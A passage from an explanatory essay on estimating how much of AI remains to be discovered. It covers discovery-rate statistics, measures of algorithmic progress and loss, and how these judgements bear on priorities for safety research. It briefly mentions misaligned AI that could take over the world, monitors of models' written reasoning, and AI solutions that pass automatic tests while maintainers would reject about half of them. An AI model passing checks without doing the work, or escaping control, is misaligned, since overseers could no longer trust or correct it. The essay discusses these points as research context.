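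Chao's formula gives very large totals from these low rates. Suppose that, of 1,000 known protein structures, 29 were each found by two teams and the rest by only one. The formula then estimates that at least 16,000 structures remain undiscovered, or 16 for each known one. At the rate for patents, it estimates about 2,500 undiscovered inventions for each known one. Taken alone, these estimates would suggest that nearly everything is undiscovered.

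The formula, however, assumes that finding something does not make people less likely to find it again. Catching one butterfly did not make Corbet less likely to catch another of the same species. But scientists check whether anyone has published an idea before they spend years on it, and patent applicants search earlier patents. Most potential rediscoveries therefore never happen or are never published.

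### Hidden repeats and copied ideas

Small changes to the invented registry show how much this matters. Suppose that 10 of the 15 people who had an idea second found the earlier report and did not submit their own. Or suppose that everyone reported, but 10 of the ideas reported once were each copied once, and the registry wrongly counted the copies as independent discoveries.

| Case | Reported once | Twice | Four times | Chance next is new | Minimum unseen |
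|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every independent report recorded | 50 | 15 | 5 | 50% | 83 |
| Ten rediscoveries go unreported | 60 | 5 | 5 | 67% | 360 |
| Ten ideas are copied once | 40 | 25 | 5 | 36% | 32 |

The number of ideas left to find is the same in all three cases, but the estimate varies more than tenfold. AI researchers copy each other and also drop projects when someone else publishes first, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The noun counts in computer science papers, for example, mostly reflect deliberate reuse. Merton pointed out that historians also rarely know how many people worked on a problem and failed.

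Research communities that cannot communicate would provide better data. If one group has found $A$ ideas, another has found $B$, and both have found $C$ of the same ideas, the total number there are to find is roughly $AB/C$. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals, and Pierre-Simon Laplace reportedly used something like it to estimate the population of France in 1802. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation. After contact resumed, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on the kind of problem he had been stuck on for twenty years. Clancy suggests checking how many of the leading Soviet papers had American counterparts. A similar comparison may one day be possible between AI companies that keep their methods secret, though their staff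 read the same papers and move between firms.

### What counts as one idea

No published study seems to have applied an unseen-species estimator to AI research as a whole. The closest precedent is about ideas for new products and businesses. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, collected 1,368 of them in five sets from students who had worked separately. If there are $T$ possible ideas, all equally likely, then $N$ proposals should contain about

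$$u = T\left(1 - e^{-N/T}\right)$$

distinct ones. Other people judged which proposals were identical, so Kornish and Ulrich could count $u$ and solve for $T$. One set contained 311 proposals for classroom technology. Treating two proposals as the same if at least 70 per cent of the judges who saw both thought so left 271 distinct ideas and implied a total of 1,103. The other four sets, on broader subjects, gave totals between 2,056 and 2,735.

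Kornish and Ulrich also counted distinct ideas with a threshold of 50 per cent. That leaves 216 ideas for classroom technology, from which their formula gives a total of about 400. A modest change in what counts as the same idea therefore reduces the estimated total by nearly two-thirds. These ideas were short product descriptions that a student could compare in seconds, whereas experts can disagree for years about whether two training methods are the same idea.

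Biologists have this trouble even with species. Wiens cites evidence that each insect species defined by its appearance may include about three more that only DNA can tell apart, which would raise the estimated number of insect species from about 6 million to about 20 million. In a study of fungal DNA, researchers found 1.1 million likely species after discarding 9.5 million candidates that each appeared in a single sequence. Chao's formula depends most on things seen only once, which are also the most likely to be mistakes. In AI, the equivalent mistake would be counting an old idea with a new name as a new idea.

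Michaël Bikard found 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that later authors habitually cite together, as if for the same discovery. According to INSEAD Knowledge, he provides four measures of how similar the two papers in each pair are, so users of his data can decide how alike papers must be to count as reporting the same discovery.

A language model can produce thousands of ideas without seeing its earlier ones, so it cannot copy them. But applying Kornish and Ulrich's formula to those ideas estimates how many the model can produce, not how many the subject contains. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), an AI agent produced 4,000 research ideas, of which only 200 were distinct by an automatic measure of similarity. The formula would estimate that the agent could produce about 200 distinct ideas in total. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), which used the formula on ideas from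 a language model, also says that it estimates only how many ideas a particular technique can reach.

Newer models have not removed this limit. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave several families of models the work that preceded real papers, and compared the models' ideas with those in the papers. The models' ideas covered a much narrower range and leaned heavily towards combining existing work. Human researchers have similar limits. As Kornish and Ulrich observe, schoolchildren and surgeons would produce very different ideas for surgical instruments, and an estimate from either group would apply only to people like them.

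### Ideas that depend on other ideas

Corbet's forecast assumed that the butterflies of Malaya would be the same on his second trip, but research changes what there is to find. Someone who surveyed AI ideas in 2016 might have estimated fairly well how many more ideas of that period would turn up. The survey could not have covered methods for improving transformers, because nobody had invented the transformer yet.

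Eriksson describes an extreme case in which all the animals live in one cave, so an explorer finds either none of them or all of them. No formula can forecast the number of new species in this case, because nothing seen outside the cave indicates how many are inside. A breakthrough in AI can resemble finding the cave. Eriksson avoids the problem by setting a limit on how many species can turn up together, but nobody knows what that limit would be for the ideas that follow a breakthrough.

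### When each discovery is harder than the last

Another approach is to measure how hard discoveries have become. Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, used size as a proxy for difficulty. Large asteroids and mammals are easier to find than small ones, but heavy chemical elements are harder to find than light ones because they are rarer and less stable. Arbesman calculated the average size of each year's discoveries, using the inverse for elements, and fitted an exponential decline in ease of discovery, $E(t) \propto e^{-rt}$.

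| Discoveries | Years | Decay rate $r$ per year | Time for ease to halve | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets | 1802–2008 | 0.0250 | 28 years | 0.93 |
| Mammal species | 1760–2003 | 0.0258 | 27 years | 0.31 |
| Chemical elements | 1669–2006 | 0.00748 | 93 years | 0.35 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. The fit is very good for minor planets and poor for the others.

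Discovery did not slow down to match. Biologists have described about 250 new mammals a decade over the long run, although the animals were getting smaller. Arbesman explains this by multiplying ease by scientific effort, which grows along an S-curve, to get the rate of discovery:

$$D(t) \propto \frac{Ke^{-r_E t}}{1 + Ae^{-r_O t}}$$

Here $r_E$ is the rate at which ease declines, $r_O$ is the growth rate of effort, $K$ is the ceiling on effort and $A$ is a constant. Fast-growing effort can hide the increasing difficulty, so a steady stream of results does not show that easy discoveries remain. The formula has had little testing. Arbesman defines it as a rate but fits it to the cumulative number of mammals discovered, which can never fall, although the formula's value eventually does.

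AI ideas have no fixed, measurable property that indicates how hard they are to find, as diameter does for asteroids and weight does for mammals. The number of researchers or the computing power behind each result could serve as a measure, but both depend on budgets as well as difficulty. New tools also make old problems easier, so an idea's difficulty changes over time.

### Faults in a fixed program

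Unseen-species estimators do work for one kind of discovery in computing, finding software faults. Security researchers look for faults with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. After a week without a failure, they want to know whether another week is worthwhile. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as a captured animal and the path it takes through the program's code as its species.

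Suppose a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and ten paths have each occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is ten in a million. If a fault would show up as behaviour the fuzzer has not yet seen, the chance that the next input exposes one can be no higher than the chance of a new path. Critics of testing had argued that no run without failures, however long, justifies any confidence that a program is free of faults. Böhme's estimate is consistent with this argument because it gives the chance of finding a fault, not the chance that one exists.

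Böhme tested the approach on six security-critical programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates were fairly accurate and improved as the tests accumulated, even though the fuzzer, AFL, does not draw its inputs independently. It builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the program, much as researchers follow up a promising result.

So a lack of independence need not ruin the estimates. Fuzzing has other advantages that AI research lacks. The program stays the same during the test, whether two inputs took the same path can be checked automatically, and the fuzzer records every repeat. But the estimate applies only to inputs that this fuzzer is likely to generate, and an attacker may try other inputs.

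## Rates of technical progress and estimates of the limits

Nobody keeps a complete record of the AI ideas that have been tried, but developers do record how much computing power, money and data they need to reach a given result. A steep fall in those requirements shows that earlier methods were wasteful, and some researchers have tried to estimate how much waste is left.

### Separating better methods from bigger budgets

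Algorithmic progress means getting the same AI performance from less computing power or data through better methods. Researchers often express it in "effective compute". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match the better model with the older algorithms. If $C$ is the computing power used and $A$ is the efficiency of the methods, effective compute is $AC$, and the scaling law for loss becomes

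$$L = a(AC)^{-\alpha}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05 and loss falls by 11 per cent from one model to the next. Effective compute must then have grown tenfold. If the developers used four times as much computing power, better methods account for the remaining factor of 2.5.

AI companies' budgets are growing so fast that it is easy to credit better methods with progress that came from higher spending. Anthropic's spending on computing power is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though not all of that money goes on training.

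In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) used experiments to separate the effects of better data and better model recipes. They trained small models on different combinations of published recipes and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025, then compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations per model, better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

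Patel and Han doubt that the result from these small models carries over to large ones such as GPT-4, which by Epoch AI's estimate took about two million times as much computing power to train. Large models have capacity to spare, so careful selection of text probably matters less for them. Many inventions in model design also stopped large training runs from breaking down, which made more computing power usable. Such an invention may add nothing to a small model's efficiency but greatly extend how far models can be scaled, so efficiency figures can miss some of the most important ideas.

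Other comparisons measure how much less money or computing power is needed to reach the same result. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, beat its score for about $73 in January 2026, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, partly because chips improved. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how a small company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, one of the leading open models, with about a fiftieth of the computing power. DeepSeek's developers could therefore have used 50 times less computing power, and nobody knows whether a further 50-fold reduction is possible.

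### The price of a given score

In September 2026 David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 13-fold a year, faster than costs had fallen for any other transformative technology. In their example, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That 750-fold fall is equivalent to more than 80-fold a year, far above their average.

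Estimates of how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls vary widely with the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on a hard mathematics contest to 1,000-fold a year for some levels of performance, and its own estimate is 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, the study looked only at open models, whose prices include little profit because many companies can run them, and divided out the falling cost of hardware, which left a decline of about 3-fold a year.

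Even that may overstate how much anyone discovered. Developers often make a cheap model by training it on the answers of an expensive one, which works only after someone has built the expensive one. Meanwhile, the newest models have become more expensive to run, by 3- to 18-fold a year according to *The Price of Progress*. The price of last year's performance can collapse whether progress at the frontier is slow or fast.

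### Longer tasks and higher scores

METR's time horizon follows the frontier itself. METR calculates it by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures, a method introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). If a task takes a person time $t$, the model's chance of completing it is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}$$

where $s$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. At $t = h$ the chance is exactly one half.

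In a capability update of November 2026, METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase a year. It had earlier reported a doubling every seven months, which is about a 3.3-fold increase a year.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the chart is based on software tasks but circulates as a sign that models may soon replace much of the world's office work. METR's own research points to another weakness. In a March 2026 note, METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI solutions that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

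The horizon has no upper limit, which is a more basic problem for estimating what is left. A model that did equally well on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so 27 hours can't be expressed as a fraction of a maximum.

The rates measure different things, and only the second of these leaves out hardware and spending:

| What researchers measured | Change per year | What can contribute |
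|---|---|---|
| Cost of training to GPT-2's level | Falls 2.5-fold | Methods, data, cheaper chips |
| Computing power for a given score, small models | Falls 1.9-fold | Methods, data |
| Cost of running a model at a given score | Falls 13-fold | Methods, data, cheaper chips, competition |
| Time horizon | Rises 10-fold | Methods, data, cheaper chips, larger budgets |

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. When Epoch AI fitted competing curves to four measures of capability, it found that progress had sped up on three. The exception was a coding test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

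nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's sped up about twofold in late 2025, and neither company shows a second acceleration. If both did so by adopting large-scale training in reasoning, the industry made one discovery and used it twice. The overall line would then show how quickly a method spread, and extrapolating it would assume that another method of similar value is waiting.

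### Seven times faster

Pretraining loss avoids some of the trouble with benchmarks, because no one has to choose tasks or mark answers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability $p$ that it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for all $N$ tokens in a text and average the negative logarithms:

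$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

The result is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Lower is better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) published OpenAI's record of this number and argued that it was the key to understanding advances in AI. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores mean that the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to 47.

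Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR how fast loss was falling. They used OpenAI's tests of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Under the ordinary scaling law, the fall should slow over time, because each tenfold increase in computing power reduces loss by the same percentage, and therefore by a smaller amount each time.

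Pachocki thinks that AI could conceivably bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation for the bend in 2026. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the breakpoint as the combined result of two years of research. A company that stalls and then catches up will produce a steep line even if nobody is finding ideas any faster. gw is not certain that this happened but argues that METR should have considered it, which seems right. Data from other companies would help to test this explanation. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also falls over time.

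Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises doubts about OpenAI's perplexity measurements. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The post doubts that, but notes that OpenAI concedes the test sample is small.

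The long flat stretch in the same chart is at least as informative as the drop. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart, while the models became much more capable. Most of the gains came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, which Kaplan notes the measure leaves out. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Someone who tracked only pretraining loss in 2025 could have concluded that AI had little room left to improve.

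The two kinds of measure disagreed again in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but the broad capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing out more text before they answer.

Unlike a time horizon, loss does have an end point. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would keep some loss, $E$:

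$$L = E + a(AC)^{-\alpha}$$

If researchers knew $E$, they could say what share of the avoidable error they had removed. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among the drawbacks of his measure. It creates the same problem as the unknown ceiling of an S-curve. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, the fall from GPT-3.5's 0.99 to 0.76 covered 59 per cent of the distance to the floor. If the floor is 0.3, it covered 33 per cent.

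### When each improvement costs more research

Rates of progress also depend on the number of researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues divided the growth rate of various technologies by the research effort behind it. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the United States economy, the growth produced by a given amount of research halved every 13 years.

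A common version of their model is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology $A$, and $S$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way, $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and $c$ is a constant. This example assumes that $\lambda = 1$ and that ten researchers can at first double the efficiency of AI software every year.

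| Efficiency | Researchers needed to keep that pace, $\beta = 0.5$ | Pace if AI does the research, $\beta = 0.5$ | Pace if AI does the research, $\beta = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 80 | 8 | 0.125 |

The last two columns assume that more efficient software means proportionally more AI researchers, so $S$ grows along with $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if $\lambda/\beta$, usually written $r$, is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers about automated AI research, and those researchers in effect disagreed about whether $r$ is above or below 1.

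Thomas Philippon objected in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity has historically grown by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. If so, a steady flow of equally good ideas would look like falling research productivity, because each idea would add a smaller percentage to a growing total. The model is also difficult to apply to AI because researchers need computing power for experiments. If that runs short, a million AI researchers may accomplish little more than a thousand would. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this a main argument against expecting runaway progress from automated research.

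The model puts no ceiling on what can be discovered, however large $\beta$ is, so ideas can get harder to find forever without running out. Progress can also slow down far from any known limit. For example, multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^3$ steps by the school method. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.8074 in 1969, and others had lowered it to 2.3755 by 1990. It then took until 2024 to reach 2.371339, according to METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). The exponent cannot go below 2, because the answer alone has $n^2$ entries. Progress has almost stopped with the exponent still about 0.37 above that limit, and mathematicians do not know whether it can be lowered to 2.

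### What a child hears

Human learning is a different kind of yardstick, since it shows what at least one physical system can do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

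Treating that ratio as room for improvement rests on three doubtful assumptions: that the child and the model start from the same place, receive the same kind of input and learn the same things.

Children also see, touch and act. Yann LeCun calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times the amount of text used to train a large language model. But much of this visual data is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk, so vision cannot fully explain how children learn language.

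A newborn's brain is also the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas a network starts from random connections. If a child's learning depends heavily on that inherited structure, a fair comparison would count some of evolution as part of the child's experience, but nobody knows how much.

Finally, Llama 3 learned far more than a child does, including law, chemistry and dozens of programming languages. Learning grammar alone takes much less text. Warstadt and colleagues ran a competition to train models on 100 million words or fewer, and the winners outperformed some models trained on trillions. Methods similar to those already in use closed much of the gap between models and children in how much text they need, at least for the abilities the competition tested.

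Even with these objections, it is clear that some way of learning a great deal from little text exists and that current models do not use it. How many discoveries it would take to reproduce it in a machine is a separate question, as it was for Hassabis's list of missing abilities.

### How far software could improve

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought tried to estimate directly how much more efficient AI software could become once AI can fully automate AI research, with the number of chips held fixed. They estimated between 6 and 16 factors of ten, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of about tenfold a year from chips and methods together.

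They combined this with a range for $r$ of 0.4 to 3.6 and a range for how much automation would initially speed up research. The model gave about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in under one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 factors of ten, so its upper end is ten billion times its lower end. A range this wide mostly reflects how little is known, but it is useful for showing which conclusions hold across the whole range. For example, even the lower end leaves room for a million-fold improvement.

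The human brain is a reference point for such estimates, but an imprecise one. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) judged that $10^{15}$ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, with plausible values from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, a thirty-year-old has used about $10^{24}$ operations over roughly $10^9$ seconds of life, a twentieth of the roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ used to train GPT-4. With Carlsmith's lower value, the brain has used 2,000 times fewer operations than GPT-4's training. With the higher value, GPT-4's training used fewer operations than the brain, although it produced something less able than an adult in most respects.

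Matching the brain would not mark the limit either, because evolution had to build brains that fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and a person cannot copy what another has learned. Estimating how much better a learner could be depends on judgement, because nobody has built or designed one. Patel and Han raise a possible obstacle that would arise much sooner. If most gains in pretraining came from collecting and selecting better text, those gains could stall once developers have used the whole internet, unless text written by models proves a good substitute. Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect a stall, but they did not test whether model-written text is a good substitute.

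### Algorithms missed for decades

Whatever the limits are, recent discoveries prove that experts had overlooked important things. A linear program is the problem of finding the best value of a weighted sum, such as an airline's total costs, under constraints that are also weighted sums. George Dantzig devised the simplex method for solving it in 1947. The method moves along the edges of the shape formed by all permitted solutions, from corner to corner, until no neighbouring corner is better. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different method always finishes in a reasonable number of steps, but the number depended on how many digits the problem's figures had.

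The question of whether an algorithm could avoid that dependence became one of the best known in the subject, and Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released such an algorithm, found by AI. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts described it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), along with a second result from the same day, AI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of such a shape.

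Before they were settled, both problems were famous and had resisted decades of work, so they looked alike to outsiders. The solution to one was an algorithm, while the other result showed that a method many people had hoped for does not exist, because no rule for choosing edges can make the simplex method quick where no short path joins two corners. For this reason alone, the number of open problems is a poor estimate of the number of undiscovered methods.

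AI answered the most famous question in optimisation a year after measured progress had slowed enough to suggest that little was left to find. METR's survey of discoveries, published in August, covers Gurobi, a commercial program for a harder family of optimisation problems. On fixed hardware, its yearly releases from 2022 to 2025 were 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent faster. The new algorithm may not make Gurobi any faster, because an algorithm with a worst-case guarantee can still be slow in ordinary use, as Khachiyan's was.

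METR looked for signs that AI had sped up discovery in general and found large differences between fields. OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 published security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. Mathematics had probably sped up too. But none of seven records of algorithmic efficiency, including Gurobi's, showed a clear acceleration. METR suggests several explanations, including that people spend more on searching for security flaws and that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret.

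Researchers cannot infer from these results how many algorithms remain undiscovered. Published successes come without a count of failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. The number of discoveries also depends on how capable the searcher is. If next year's models solve ten times as many problems, the number of solvable problems will not have changed. The famous lists also contain only questions that people could already state.

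The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes research breakthroughs as hard to forecast and considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Some individuals make bolder predictions. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, whom METR quotes, predicted in August that "say 99%" of the current questions in mathematics would be completely solved by the end of 2026. He limited his prediction to the questions people were asking then, because he said they would go on to ask new ones.

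## How these judgements affect research priorities for trustworthy AI

Researchers and funders have to choose projects without knowing how much of AI remains to be discovered. The choice is especially hard in trustworthy AI, meaning AI that people can show, with evidence, to be reliable, safe, honest and fair. Much of this work concerns the details of particular systems, so a researcher could spend five years learning to monitor transformers and then find that nobody builds them any more.

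People who think AI is young often reason as follows:

1. New methods will replace the present ones.
2. Work tied to the present methods will then lose most of its value.
3. Research on trustworthy AI should therefore favour foundations and a range of approaches.

The conclusion depends on the unstated assumptions that foundations will keep their value after the change, that researchers will finish them in time for anyone to use them, and that work on present systems will do too little good before the change to justify the resources it takes.

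### Which methods will be in use when it matters

If AI paradigms change at a constant rate of three every 70 years, there is a 35 per cent chance of another change within ten years. The methods that matter most for safety, however, are the ones developers will be using when AI becomes most dangerous. Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) forecasts when "transformative" AI will arrive, which loosely means AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His median date is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

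Combining the constant rate with Ord's dates gives a rough idea of whether deep learning will still be the leading approach by then:

| Transformative AI arrives in | Chance that deep learning still leads |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 88% |
| 2038 | 60% |
| 2050 | 36% |
| 2126 | 1% |

It can therefore be almost certain that new methods will eventually replace deep learning, but unlikely that they will do so by the time that matters. The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful, however. Ord expects the core technologies of AI to change a great deal by 2035, and notes that transformers and large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote.

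Projects also differ in their risk of becoming obsolete. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is useless if models stop reasoning in words, even if they are still neural networks, while a filter that checks a system's outputs could work with almost any kind of AI.

### Working on known methods

In November 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for the opposite priority. He thought developers might match human abilities by improving and enlarging their existing learning systems, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI and wanted it to be the largest focus of alignment research, though he put its probability at only "more than 10 per cent".

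One of his reasons was that people could start immediately. The alignment proposals of the time hardly depended on what developers would learn by building such an AI. He thought having the finished system might make the work several times more efficient, but would not suddenly show researchers how to proceed.

He also put a limit on how much value researchers lose on average by guessing wrong. Suppose there are several possible designs, each needing completely different safety work, and the most likely has a probability of 40 per cent. Someone who works on that design has a 40 per cent chance of being right, so knowing the design in advance would make the work at most 2.5 times as valuable on average. The individual researcher still takes a large risk, because there is a 60 per cent chance that the work would be wasted.

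Christiano's argument from urgency is stronger. He guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. Developers would also be more likely to have used known methods if it arrived early. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that powerful AI comes early from known methods and a 70 per cent chance that it comes late from new ones. Counting the early case ten times as heavily gives it a weight of 3, against 0.7 for the late case, which is 81 per cent of the total. A researcher who expects powerful AI to come from new methods can therefore still give priority to work on present ones.

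Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought nobody could align such systems without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show a problem has no solution, because one must rule out every possible solution, including those nobody has imagined. If researchers found strong evidence that the problem was insoluble, developers would know they could not catch up on safety later and would have to coordinate instead.

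Christiano's later work is a good test of whether early research can stay useful when methods change. In June 2017, the same month Google researchers posted the transformer paper, he and his colleagues published a way to train a system from people's judgements. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to what they wanted, and the system learned from their choices. The team tried this on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI later used the same approach to train language models to follow instructions, so it carried over to a kind of system it was not designed for.

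### When early work pays off

Ord had given very different advice in July 2014, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which concerns threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He wrote that people are "nearsighted" about time, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. A researcher who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may learn that the danger came from something else, that regulation would have done more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

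Other work is better done early. The sooner researchers find out that their field is heading in the wrong direction, the more it helps. Training people early also brings benefits for longer, and an hour spent recruiting others may add a hundred hours of later work. Research with many stages that must be done in sequence needs an early start too, though Ord was least sure how much weight to give this. He accepted that some specific research should come early, for instance to find out whether a risk is real or to win academic respect for the subject.

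Ord and Christiano disagreed about how much an early researcher can know. Training from human judgements supports Christiano's view, but the history of interpretability supports Ord's, because many groups organised their work around an account of neurons that one of its originators now rejects. Neither case shows how often early safety research proves useful, because nobody has counted the projects that failed.

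Ord's advice in 2014 also relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. In 2026 he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years. He therefore recommends some extra preparation for an early arrival, though he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be preparing for it too much. A book or research programme that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have without a deadline. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time once the risk of being too late is included.

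Ord's 80 per cent allows only for the risk that the work comes too late. At the constant rate, a five-year project tied to deep learning also has about a 19 per cent risk that the methods change before it finishes. If the two risks are independent and either would make the project worthless, it keeps about 65 per cent of its value. But Ord also mentions that fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so each person's direct work counts for more now.

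### Breadth and foundations are different goals

In 2025 the AAAI answered the US government's request for ideas for a national AI plan. In its *AI Action Plan RFI Response*, it asks for basic research funding to cultivate "many different approaches, not just the most prominent or popular". Like Jensen and colleagues, the AAAI points to the public money behind neural networks. The US defence research agency DARPA supported Geoffrey Hinton and others in the mid-1980s as they developed the basic training algorithms, which performed poorly until computers became much faster. The US Air Force also paid for early work on reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train language models.

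These are good examples of research that became valuable long after it looked unpromising, but they were chosen because they succeeded. AAAI does not list the approaches that governments funded for decades without result. Neural networks took about 25 years to go from those algorithms to AlexNet, and reinforcement learning took longer to reach language models. If transformative AI comes near Ord's median date, a project started now with a similar delay would become useful too late.

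AAAI's argument for breadth is mainly about advancing AI and the industries that use it. AAAI deals with safety separately, asking for more money for the government's AI Safety Institute and for the institute's staff to grow by 10 per cent a year. A wide range of approaches to AI could make safety harder, because each successful one would need its own safety research. The case for breadth applies better to safety research itself, because if one way of checking a system fails, others that rely on different assumptions may still work.

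A theory of deep learning would be a foundation for trustworthy AI, but a fairly narrow one. Simon and colleagues want such a theory partly for safety. They expect governments will need to regulate AI in some form, and argue that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate. A theory that identified the important variables and mechanisms could help people make models reliable and keep them under control, partly by giving interpretability a firmer basis.

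Their theory would start from how a neural network trains, so it should still apply if transformers are replaced by another kind of neural network. It might explain little about a system that learned in some other way, so a researcher who expects neural networks to disappear has less reason to work on it.

### A worked example

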